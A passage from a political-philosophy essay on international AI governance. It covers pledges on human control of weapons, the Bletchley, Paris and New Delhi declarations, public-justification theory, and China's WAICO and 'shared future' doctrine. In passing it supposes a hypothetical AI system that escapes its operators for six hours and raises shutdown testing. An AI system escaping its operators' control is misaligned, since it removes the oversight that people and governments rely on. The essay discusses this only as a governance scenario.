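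Arvia's president thinks of control as a chain of command. Voters choose a president, who gives authority to commanders, who must answer for how they use it. The United States works roughly like this. Only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, but authority over other weapons passes down through the defence secretary. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each target. If Arvia has a similar rule, it can't easily object that the officer was too quick, since its own commanders may send out drones that choose targets within a set area. Arvia will instead ask who approved the attack and whether Belmark will punish him for the civilian deaths. If Belmark says that a party committee decided collectively, Arvia will suspect that nobody will be held responsible.

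Arvia's position also leads to a dispute. Its president could authorise a system in advance to return fire on any missile site that attacks Arvia, with no further approval. The president would say that an elected leader made the decision, while Belmark would say that a machine did, even though Belmark's own reading would allow the same arrangement.

A human-rights lawyer would find both governments too lenient. Since 2013, campaigners against autonomous weapons have promoted the phrase "meaningful human control", roughly meaning that a person has the time and information to judge whether each target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The officer had no time to do this for at least 50 of the 60 targets, so the lawyer would conclude that Belmark broke its promise. She would also object to many of Arvia's drone attacks. Neither government is likely to volunteer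 for a standard that it fails, and the families of the people on the boat cannot insist on such a standard because they are not parties to the promise.

Bessent's word "major" would cause another dispute. If the promise covered only operations with 50 or more targets, Belmark could order six attacks on ten targets each and say that none was major. Arvia would call them a single operation. The three readings of "control" would not settle this, because the dispute is about how to count operations.

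### Whether the same words hide a disagreement

These disputes support an obvious objection to Walzer. Two governments can repeat the same words and agree on very little, and an observer who infers a shared norm from the repetition is mistaking careful drafting for morality. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree about a particular case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. The marchers and their foreign sympathisers could all object to the same arrests without sharing a theory. The parties to a pledge on human control, however, have agreed on an abstract phrase and left most of the particular cases open.

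Walzer would probably reply that he never relied on the words alone. He understood the signs in Prague because he could see what the marchers were protesting against. Thin norms are mainly prohibitions, so two societies share one if both would recognise a flagrant violation of it. He also expected the agreement to be limited. He wrote that outsiders march with the protesters for a time and then return to their own parades. Elsewhere in the book he said that democracy in China would have to be Chinese, and he could say the same about human control of AI.

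This is a good reply in the case of Lima. If a program launched a nuclear missile without orders, Belmark's leaders would be appalled that a machine had usurped the party's authority. Arvia's president would be appalled that no commander had made the decision, and the lawyer would be appalled that nobody had weighed the deaths. They would condemn the same act for reasons from their own outlooks, which is close to what Walzer meant by repetition.

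Walzer's reply is weaker for Shenzhen. Armed forces will use AI far more often in attacks like the one in the strait than in nuclear launches that nobody ordered, and the three readings differ on that attack. His reply also assumes that people can see when someone has violated the norm. Czechs knew their newspapers lied, but the wreck of a patrol boat looks the same whether a person or a program chose the boat as a target, and the attacker keeps the records. The talks and incident notices that Washington and Beijing began in 2026 might eventually help, if they come to cover military systems.

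A pact also needs a single rule for inspectors to apply. The repetition of a norm across societies cannot supply one, because two societies can live indefinitely with different versions of it. Arvia and Belmark might agree, say, that an officer must spend at least two minutes on each target. Neither state's own morality would specify that number, so the obligation to respect it would have to come from the agreement. A shared norm can still give both states a reason to negotiate, and give their critics grounds to complain if the rule turns out to be empty.

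### Walzer's minimum also forbids tyranny

Thin survival morality is named after Walzer's thin norms but covers less. His norms prohibit oppression and tyranny as well as murder, and his main example is a crowd in Prague demonstrating against a one-party state. There, thin morality justified people's demand for control over their rulers. The Lima and Shenzhen pledges came from rulers, who have their own interest in human control because they would be the ones exercising it. Any leader, elected or not, wants the country's missiles to launch only on an order, and would want this even without caring about anyone else's life.

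The Lima pledge is the clearer of the two, but it is weak evidence of a shared morality because each government promised something it would probably do anyway.

Walzer's theory gives little support to a defender of thin survival morality who leaves tyranny out of the minimum on the ground that only liberal societies object to it. When a king asked Mencius whether a subject may kill his ruler, Mencius replied that the man who overthrew the tyrant Zhou had punished a criminal, not murdered a king. So Chinese moral thought contains a condemnation of tyranny at least as plain as its remark about weapons. The practical reason for omitting tyranny from a pact is that a government might refuse to sign, but such a refusal would not show that the societies' moralities differ on the point.

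Supporters of survival pacts would do better to concede that such a pact rests on only part of Walzer's minimum. Two governments can agree that mass killing is wrong even if one regards the other as a tyranny, and a rule against killing is still a moral rule even though others exist. I think most supporters would accept this, and it leaves them with a defensible position.

The concession has a drawback, because a moral rule against killing protects everyone, including a government's own subjects and people in countries too weak to retaliate. A government that accepts the rule only for disasters that could reach its own leaders is closer to Hart's slave-owners, who were scrupulous towards one another, than to the people who sympathised with the marchers in Prague. Neither the Lima pledge nor either account of Shenzhen mentions people whose deaths would do the two governments no harm.

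## The Bletchley and Paris declarations: shared reasons or different ones

Unlike the Lima and Shenzhen pledges, the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit has the stated aim of benefiting everyone. Delegations from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) affirms that AI should be safe "for the good of all". It lists the countries as "represented", not as signatories, but the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023) records that those attending agreed to it.

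In February 2025 a larger group met in Paris for the AI Action Summit and endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The Bletchley text is also full of values beyond survival, so the split in Paris does not show that governments can agree on survival but not on wider values. The Paris text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, develops those wider values further and drops the warnings of catastrophe.

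| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Nothing | Survival |
| Control | Systems that do not follow human intent | Nothing | Survival |
| Misuse | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Nothing specific | Mostly survival |
| Frontier developers | A "particularly strong responsibility" to test for safety | A note of earlier voluntary commitments | Mostly survival |
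| Rights | Human rights, fairness, privacy, bias | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity | Wider values |
| Development | Help for poorer countries to build AI capacity | The same, with access to AI as the first priority | Wider values |
| Economy and environment | Brief mentions of growth, clean energy and climate | Jobs, market concentration, AI's energy use | Wider values |

Even Bletchley's survival clauses are cautious. They commit governments to studying the dangers and acting "as appropriate", but they do not mention extinction or forbid anything. The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley summit and wanted AI to be safe and secure, but the only risk they singled out in their paragraph on trust and safety was to "information integrity".

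### The reasons governments gave

Britain, the United States and China all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but they emphasised different things. Britain's case for the summit was that the country had to tackle AI's risks to seize its benefits, as a minister told MPs in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, said in London during the summit that governments should address the full range of risks, including discrimination and disinformation that were already harming people. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI.

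Britain complained that the Paris statement did too little. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, added that Britain had tried to negotiate the wording but could not reach agreement on every part. Britain's concern about security was probably sincere, since it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit. Still, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to find anything in the text that the government disagreed with.

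According to the Law Gazette, the American government, by then under Trump, declined to give its reasons, and the two allies had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". The best clue to the American reasons is the US vice-president's speech, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and asked for international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it.

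*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports wide speculation that language about diversity and inclusivity also put the Americans off. That is plausible, since the administration was removing such language from its own policies. But "diversity" in the Paris text mostly refers to languages and the AI industry, and nobody in the American government confirmed the explanation.

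China's representative in Paris, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, spoke of developing AI, keeping it secure and sharing the results. These aims explain China's interest in the development clauses better than they explain its acceptance of the human rights wording in both texts. Neither text defines the rights or provides a way to check whether they are respected, so China gave up little by accepting the wording.

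### One shared reason or two sufficient ones

Philosophers of public justification ask how a single rule can be justified to people with different outlooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a general form of their principle: a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient for someone if it favours the law and nothing else that person has reason to believe or value defeats it.

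Fred D'Agostino, in *Free Public Reason* (1996), distinguished two ways of meeting this condition. In a consensus justification, every member has the same sufficient reason, while in a convergence justification, their sufficient reasons may differ. Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), and Kevin Vallier defend convergence. Convergence works much like a trade of apples for bananas, in which both people gain and neither needs to know why the other wanted to trade.

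Suppose Arvia and Belmark consider a rule that no laboratory may release a large AI system until outside testers confirm that people can shut it down.

| Case | Arvia's reason | Belmark's reason | Is the rule justified to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reason | A system nobody can stop could kill people in both countries | The same | Yes, by consensus |
| Two separate reasons | Citizens have a right not to face grave danger without their consent | The party must be able to overrule anything that operates in Belmark | Yes, by convergence only |
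| A shared reason that is defeated | A system nobody can stop could kill people in both countries | The same, but the rule would keep Belmark's laboratories permanently behind, which it considers worse | No, unless shared values are enough |

Theorists disagree about the last case. Billingham's *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* gives the example of Anthony and Belinda, who both value equality and freedom but weigh them differently. Anthony thinks a certain law is justified, while Belinda has decisive reason to reject it. Jonathan Quong, a leading consensus theorist, would allow the law because a reasonable balance of their shared values supports it. Billingham replies that this ignores the reasons Belinda actually has. Following Gaus, he holds that each person must have reason to prefer a law to having no law on the matter, though it need not be anyone's favourite.

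The shared reason in the table is also harder to find than it looks, because it concerns deaths in both countries. If each government fears only for its own people, their pact can have a convergence justification but not a consensus justification, so it would not be evidence of thin survival morality.

Most of these theorists wrote about coercive laws within one country, and the AI declarations coerce nobody. Gaus, however, extended the idea to the moral demands people make of one another, and one government makes such a demand when it tells another to honour what it agreed at Bletchley. Treating each government as one member of the public is a bigger simplification, because its people may have objections that it doesn't pass on.

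### The case for convergence and three objections

In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (2010), Vallier argues that convergence respects diversity and liberty better than consensus does. Under consensus, only shared reasons count, so a religious citizen must set aside her religious beliefs when deciding whether a law is justified to her. Under convergence, those beliefs can count for or against the law. Vallier requires only that a reason be intelligible, meaning that others can see it as a reason for her by her own standards.

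Some theorists prefer a middle position, in which reasons may differ but must rest on common standards of evaluation. Vallier replies that even arguments from religious testimony can meet those standards, according to a discussion of one of his books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Liberal Politics and Public Faith*, so the requirement fails to exclude what its supporters want to exclude.

Vallier's argument is attractive for a pact between rivals because Belmark would not have to accept Arvia's theory of rights, and Arvia would not have to accept the supremacy of Belmark's party. The weaker state could also refuse a rule for reasons that the stronger one does not share. But the argument depends on respect for persons, and a government has no conscience of its own to respect. Belmark's reasons therefore deserve consideration only if they are in some way its people's reasons, which is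 hard to establish in a one-party state.

Quong objects that convergence makes people insincere. In his example, Alf and Betty support a law for different reasons, each drawn from their own outlook. Alf thinks Betty's outlook is false, so in his view she has no good reason to accept the law, and he manipulates her by relying on her mistake. Billingham answers that someone can be justified in believing something false. Aristotle was justified in thinking that the sun went round the earth, given what he knew. Alf can therefore honestly say that the law is justified to Betty.

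Billingham accepts that Alf may not rely on a belief of Betty's that rests on information he knows to be false, when the truth is easily available to her. This limit matters more between states, because they keep secrets. Suppose Belmark accepts the testing rule because it believes a report that one of Arvia's systems nearly escaped last year. Arvia knows the report was forged and keeps quiet. Arvia would then be gaining Belmark's agreement by deception, even if it had a good reason of its own for the rule.

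A more practical worry is that a pact may be less stable when the parties have different reasons for it, because those reasons can lapse at different times. Even Rawls's overlapping consensus involves this kind of convergence, despite its name, because the parties' moral reasons can differ. Suppose each reason independently has a 20 per cent chance of losing its force within ten years. A pact that rests on one shared reason then has an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long. If Arvia and Belmark each rely on a different reason, both reasons must survive, and the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent.

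Having both kinds of reason is best. If each state has the shared reason and a separate one, and either is enough, the chance rises to 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.64), or about 93 per cent. Vallier can accept this, since convergence allows shared reasons without requiring them.

Each side also needs evidence that the other's reason still holds. Vallier and John Thrasher doubt that talk of shared reasons provides much evidence, because such talk takes little effort. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich suggest that arguing in the terms of someone else's outlook is a better signal of willingness to cooperate, because learning those terms takes effort. A foreign ministry with a good language model can now argue this way with very little effort, so the signal is probably weaker than it was when they wrote in 2016.

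The objection that matters most to inspectors is that states with different reasons for a pact may interpret it differently. Quong thinks shared reasons give people a "mutually acceptable standard" for settling disputes, and that people without them may be unable even to argue productively. Suppose Belmark updates a system it has already tested, making it far better at hacking without affecting the party's off-switch. Arvia, whose reason for the pact is the danger to its citizens, wants a new test. Belmark, whose reason is the party's control, sees no need for one.

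If Arvia and Belmark had adopted the rule because of a danger to both populations, they could at least ask whether the update had increased that danger. They might still disagree about how much extra danger justifies the delay, just as Anthony and Belinda disagree about freedom and equality. Under treaty law, interpreters must consider a treaty's object and purpose. Arvia and Belmark could therefore partly remedy the problem by writing into the text that testing is meant to prevent harm to either population, even if they wanted the rule for different reasons.

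### Whether peace gives a pact moral standing

Consensus and convergence theorists both look for justification in the parties' reasons. A third group of philosophers thinks a modus vivendi can have moral standing because of the peace it brings, even if the parties keep it mostly out of self-interest. John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), defends modus vivendi as a way for people with conflicting values to live together without expecting the conflict to end. John Horton, in *Realism, Liberal Moralism and a Political Theory of Modus Vivendi* (2010), adds that the parties must find the terms acceptable, for any mix of moral and prudential reasons, so simply subduing someone does not count.

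Fabian Wendt's *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification* (2016) makes the most direct moral claim, that peace is a moral value distinct from justice. On his view, an arrangement that secures peace can be worth supporting even if it is unjust or lacks a public justification. Gray, more guardedly, thinks peace is worth pursuing because it serves interests found in nearly every way of life, but he does not think it always comes first.

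This position separates the worth of a pact from the motives of those who keep it. Someone who accepts Rawls's contrast can still agree that a self-interested truce is morally better than a war. But Rawls worried about what happens when power shifts, and the worth of a truce doesn't by itself make a stronger party keep it.

In the earlier example with inspectors, Arvia left the pact once a technical breakthrough raised its gain from a breach to 12, against an expected loss of 9. Suppose Arvia's leaders also care about peace for its own sake and count losing it as a further 4. The total loss is now 13, so they stay. If the gain rises to 14, they leave. Valuing peace therefore makes the pact sturdier, but a large enough shift of power can still break it unless the leaders think that peace outweighs any possible gain. If they give peace no weight, its value may still be a good reason for citizens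 and other countries to press them to stay.

Defenders of modus vivendi can reply that a shift of power need not end an arrangement, because the parties can renegotiate. Arvia might ask for a larger share of the chips instead of leaving. Renegotiation works best when power shifts slowly and the weaker side still has something to offer. If a breakthrough in AI gave Arvia a decisive advantage within months, Belmark might have nothing left to bargain with.

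Peace is also a narrower aim than survival. Two countries could be at peace for decades and still lose control of a system that neither built as a weapon. To extend his argument to that danger, Wendt would have to treat avoiding catastrophe as a moral value too. Most people would readily agree that it is one, but it would not follow that rival states share it.

### Whether wider values broke the agreement in Paris

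The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to consensus in its clauses on catastrophe. The participants planned to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", and the British chair's summary called the result a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks. But they agreed on a judgement about danger, which each could accept out of concern for its own country. The declaration as a whole is better described as convergence, or agreement for different reasons. Wu argued about equal rights to develop AI and Harris about present harms, and a clause allowing approaches to "differ based on national circumstances" accommodated both.

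Convergence also fits the governments that signed in Paris, which could sign for the sake of wider access to AI, research on its energy use or limits on market concentration. It even fits the two refusals, since Britain and the United States seem to have refused for different reasons. Neither declaration is much like a modus vivendi, because nobody gave anything up in exchange for the other side's restraint, so a state that grew stronger would have little to gain by breaking either one.

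The Paris refusals are weak evidence that wider values break agreement. Harris had wanted more attention to present harms such as discrimination, and the Biden administration accepted a Bletchley text that mentions human rights, bias and inclusion. The administration had changed by February 2025, which may explain the American refusal just as well as the change of text does. China, which might be expected to object to human rights wording, accepted it both times. Britain's stated reason for refusing was that the text had too little on security and governance. This is puzzling under Gaus's test, because a statement with gaps can still be better than none. Perhaps the British government thought that signing a weak text would make a stronger one less likely.

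Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which all attended the Bletchley summit, are also missing from the Canadian list of Paris signatories. That list names 58 countries, but Climate Action counted 61, so some of the four may have signed later. The absent governments probably did not all have the same objection.

The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The declaration starts from the principle of welfare for all and covers affordable access to AI, retraining for workers and energy efficiency. So governments with opposed political systems can agree on values well beyond survival. But it does not mention human rights, gender or catastrophe. Its initiatives are voluntary, and Daily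 Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

The outcome in New Delhi therefore has two possible explanations. Particular wording, such as that on gender equality, may have deterred some governments from signing in Paris, or governments may sign more readily when a declaration requires less of them. A declaration confined to catastrophic risk would have been a better test, but none was offered in Paris. Vance's remark that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety suggests that the United States might have refused to sign that too.

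## China's "shared future for mankind" as a basis for AI rules

China presents its own AI rules as part of building a "community with a shared future for mankind", the main slogan of its foreign policy under Xi. The Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, by contrast, were not based on any one government's philosophy. When Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control, he repeated a line from one of China's texts. Other governments may agree with that line but be unsure what else they would be accepting by endorsing it.

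The Chinese phrase is closer to "community of common destiny". Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, used it in 2012, and China added it to the preamble of its constitution in 2018. Officially, it means that countries now depend on each other so heavily that none can be safe or prosperous alone. An expert committee under the science ministry brought the phrase into AI policy with its 2019 principles for responsible AI, and a government paper on military AI used it in 2021.

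Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a short list of non-binding principles. Its stated purpose is AI that benefits humanity and helps build the community with a shared future.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. It opens by calling AI a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks (translated from Xinhua, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)*, 2025). Only one of its thirteen points is mainly about safety, and most of the others concern innovation, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. The premier, Li Qiang, presented the plan in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

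### The organisation at the end of 2026

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The summary doesn't use the phrase "shared future", but it does include "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a formula Beijing also uses for the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme.

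Eight more countries had signed by August, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 signatories on its list include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia, but not the United States, India or any European Union member.

China's legislature approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision published by Beijing Daily as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He still spoke of preparing the organisation and bringing it into operation. The agreement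 needs three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO did not yet exist in law, although it had a founding text and a seat.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, gives the most detailed account of the text, article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, so a weapons pledge like the one in Shenzhen falls outside it. Its functions are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development and work with the UN. Magliveras mentions no inspectors or power to stop a dangerous project. Members can leave at a year's notice. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) adds the assurance that joining will place no "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development.

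Dealing with AI's risks is the last of the agreement's four purposes, so WAICO is better described as a development pact with a survival clause than as a survival pact.

It could still eventually make rules. Its Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 countries ratify, the quorum would be 26, and as few as 18 members could adopt a standard. That is less than half the membership, and it is unclear how far the standard would bind the rest.

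### What China asks other states to accept

The 2023 Initiative remains the fullest short statement of the Chinese position. Some of its claims could come from almost any government, while others take a side in existing disputes.

| The Initiative's position | Would a rival accept it? |
|---|---|
| AI always remains under human control | Yes, at least in words |
| States cooperate to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI | Yes, though they disagree about who is a terrorist |
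| Testing depends on how risky a system is | Yes |
| Every state has an equal right to develop and use AI | Disputed, since US export controls deny some states the best chips |
| Suppliers respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve | Disputed where those laws require censorship |
| Nobody uses AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs or social system | Disputed, since some governments count criticism as interference |
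| States do not form exclusive groups or technology monopolies to hold others back | Disputed, since the obvious target is American policy |

There is good evidence that the clause on misuse is acceptable to Washington. In May 2026 Bessent said he wanted a protocol with China to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that this moved the conversation away from what the two states might do to each other and towards a threat they share.

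Even the acceptable claims depend on who interprets them. The Initiative names "extreme forces" alongside terrorists. Officials in Xinjiang, a largely Muslim region of China, have treated face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism, so a state that helps keep AI from people Beijing calls extremists could end up helping to police a religion. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly argues that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration.

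The claim to equal development can also conflict with survival. Suppose Arvia's largest AI system uses 100 units of computing power, Belmark's uses 60, and nobody can reliably control a system above 80. If both states freeze their systems, Arvia keeps a dangerous one and Belmark can fairly complain of unequal treatment. An equal ceiling of 100 would satisfy Belmark but allow two dangerous systems instead of one. Only an equal ceiling of 80 or less is both equal and safe. At 80, Arvia has to shut its system down while Belmark gives up nothing it already has. Equal development will therefore usually appeal more to the state that is behind.

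### The case that the doctrine is thin

Defenders of the slogan can point out that it leaves every society's morality alone. In a September 2023 white paper on the shared future, the Chinese government says the aim is not to replace one system or civilisation with another. It says countries with different ideologies and histories should find the interests and responsibilities they have in common. This is close to Walzer's idea of thin norms that recur across separate moralities.

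The emphasis on sovereignty can also be legitimate rather than an autocrat's excuse. The UN Charter, which the United States helped to write, rests on the sovereign equality of its members. For a former colony, sovereignty is protection against stronger countries that once claimed to know what was good for it. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, appealed to the memory of colonial rule in March 2025 when he said that China belongs to the Global South because "we have fought colonialism and hegemonism together", as China Leadership Monitor reports.

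Some Chinese philosophy supports the thin reading without relying on the party. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has spent two decades reviving the ancient idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as a model of world order. He argues that states that have to live together should minimise the harm they do to each other before they try to maximise their own gains. People don't have to be Confucian to accept this rule. If Arvia followed it, it would not carry out the secret training run that self-interest led it to choose when there were no inspectors.

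WAICO's membership also fits this reading, since it includes Muslim, Orthodox, Catholic and Buddhist countries and several working democracies. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. He also said that every nation needs a seat at the table.

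The range of members is weaker evidence of shared moral belief than it looks, because they had other reasons to join. China has promised about 5,000 training places, mostly through regional forums, and its open models are cheap. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak research institute, Veronika Blablová thinks that WAICO's attraction lies in the AI capabilities it may offer. A government that joins to get its engineers trained has not thereby endorsed China's idea of a shared future for mankind. Theorists of public justification call this convergence, meaning that parties accept the same arrangement for different reasons.

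### The case that it is thick

Critics think the slogan expresses a political theory that puts the state before the individual. The political scientists Andrew Nathan and Boshu Zhang, in *A Shared Future for Mankind* (2022), treat the slogan as foreign-policy rhetoric and compare it with China's conduct under Xi. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, makes a similar criticism of WAICO in the CEIAS collection. He argues that China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", a norm under which human rights law places no real limits on how governments run their digital systems. In practice, he says, this means deferring to state control of information.

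The wording of the Initiative gives the critics some support. It asks developers to respect "humanity's common values", and the official list of those values is peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Human rights are not on the list. The party chose the phrase "common values" with care, since an internal directive of 2013, known as Document No. 9, had told officials to resist the promotion of "universal values". Elsewhere the Initiative speaks of "the rights and interests of humanity", which a government can claim to serve without owing anything to a particular person. (It does ask for the protection of privacy, and it opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender, so individuals are not absent altogether.)

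The respect for diversity also applies mainly between states, because in the official doctrine a civilisation's government nearly always speaks for it. A Uyghur poet or a lawyer in Shanghai belongs to Chinese civilisation as much as Xi does, but neither can appeal to the diversity of civilisations against him. In 2018, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution that used the slogan, by 28 votes to 1 with 17 abstentions. The United States cast the vote against, arguing that such language would benefit autocratic states at the expense of people's rights.

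Chinese tradition doesn't require this ranking. Zhao's *tianxia* takes the whole world as its basic political unit, which would weaken state sovereignty, whereas the official doctrine strengthens it. The Shanghai historian Xu Jilin argues for a *tianxia* with no centre and no hierarchy, and has criticised Chinese intellectuals who set a special national path against universal values. An outsider can therefore object to the official doctrine without objecting to Chinese thought. Fudan University's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026) aims to combine "global vision with Chinese subjectivity", meaning roughly China's own standpoint, but the work of Zhao and Xu shows that Chinese thinkers can differ widely on what that standpoint is.

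The critics are persuasive about the doctrine but less so about the clauses within it. On Walzer's account, thin norms are always found within thick doctrines. A Chinese official may want AI under human control because the party must rule, and may also be appalled at the thought of millions of deaths. Blablová adds a practical doubt about arguing over texts, since she expects norms to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through documents. If she is right, a country that runs its ministries on Chinese models could absorb more of the doctrine than one that signs a declaration.

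### American and European texts

Americans also present their own values as universal. Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States would build its own best practices and "U.S. values" into AI models and then spread them abroad. The Fudan University analysis quotes these remarks from Reuters and interprets them as a sign that the United States wants to compete over norms, which seems fair. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published three days before the Chinese plan of July 2025, called for international rules that "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence. A Malaysian or Kenyan official could ask why American rules are any less national than China's.

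European texts make a more careful claim with the same structure. The preamble to the Treaty on European Union traces "universal values" such as human rights, democracy and the rule of law to the "cultural, religious and humanist inheritance of Europe". The EU's AI Act of 2024 then applies those values to products, including those that foreign companies sell in Europe. A value's origin doesn't determine how widely it applies, and people outside Europe helped to establish these values, including the Chinese diplomat P. C. Chang, who was among the main drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Even so, a doctrine that describes its home region as the source of universal morality is thick in the same way as one that describes China as the natural partner of mankind.

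Someone in Poland or Portugal can take their own government to court for violating the European rights it signed up to, and sometimes wins. China's "shared future" doctrine gives nobody a comparable claim against Beijing. This is an advantage of the European approach for anyone who thinks a universal morality should restrain the people who proclaim it. But the approach has two limits that matter for survival pacts. The EU's AI Act does not cover military or national security uses, where many of the worst dangers lie, and it gives people outside Europe little say over rules that may decide which systems they can buy.

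### What a signature endorses

In 2020, the draft of a UN declaration for the organization's seventy-fifth anniversary included the phrase "shared vision of a common future". Britain, on behalf of several allies, and India objected because the phrase resembled the Chinese slogan. Diplomats replaced it with a promise to strengthen global governance "for the common future of present and coming generations", which every member accepted. The new wording means almost the same thing, but governments had not wanted to appear to side with China.

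India's position suggests that this concern can matter more than the content. India has not joined WAICO, although as a former colony that guards its sovereignty closely, it should find much of the Chinese doctrine appealing. It also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and political grouping, but is not among the nine states named in that group's declaration on AI, which appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The declaration does not explain India's absence. *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from MP-IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, describes Chinese AI diplomacy as a bid to lead the world on norms, which may be the reason.

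A state can commit to a rule without sharing another party's reasons for proposing it. When it signs, it can also publish a statement of how it understands the text. The "shared future" framing still has some legal weight if it appears in a treaty's preamble, because lawyers use the preamble to interpret the treaty's clauses.

Suppose Belmark proposes a treaty that begins, "To build a shared future among sovereign states that do not interfere in each other's affairs, the parties will keep AI under human control." Arvia signs because it wants AI kept under human control. A year later, an Arvian newspaper reports that one of Belmark's systems escaped its operators for six hours, and Arvia's government asks for an explanation. Belmark replies that the question is interference, which the treaty exists to prevent. Arvia can fairly answer that a duty to control AI is worthless if nobody may ask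 whether it is being met. But Arvia would not have needed this argument if the treaty had begun, "To protect the people of both countries from AI that nobody controls."

Neutral wording is worth having for this reason, but it cannot be fully neutral. International law generally leaves a state free to do what it has not agreed to give up, so a treaty that mentions neither sovereignty nor rights leaves each government in charge of its own people. That outcome is much closer to what Beijing wants than to what a human-rights lawyer wants.

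The disagreement can also return in the details of a survival clause. Arvia might ask for a sentence protecting any engineer who tells the inspectors about a loss of control. Arvia would see this simply as a safety measure, since the engineers will usually know first, but Belmark would see it as a foreign power encouraging Belmark's citizens to report on their own state.

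## Domestic AI safety rules: whose survival they protect

Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both claimed Milan and went to war over it. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant repeats a joke in which Francis pledges perfect harmony with Charles by saying, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both rulers could have sworn to this and kept fighting, because each wanted Milan for himself.

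Kant disagreed with philosophers who thought that the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everyone has it. He replied that people each want their own happiness, so a rule that everyone should pursue it would produce conflict. Even if everyone happened to enjoy the same things and agreed on how to get them, he argued, their harmony would still be accidental and so could not give anyone a duty.

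Governments that want to survive can all succeed, unlike Francis I and Charles V, who each wanted Milan for himself. But a government's "survival" can mean that its people stay alive or that its present rulers stay in power, and these aims can conflict.

### Aims that depend on who holds them

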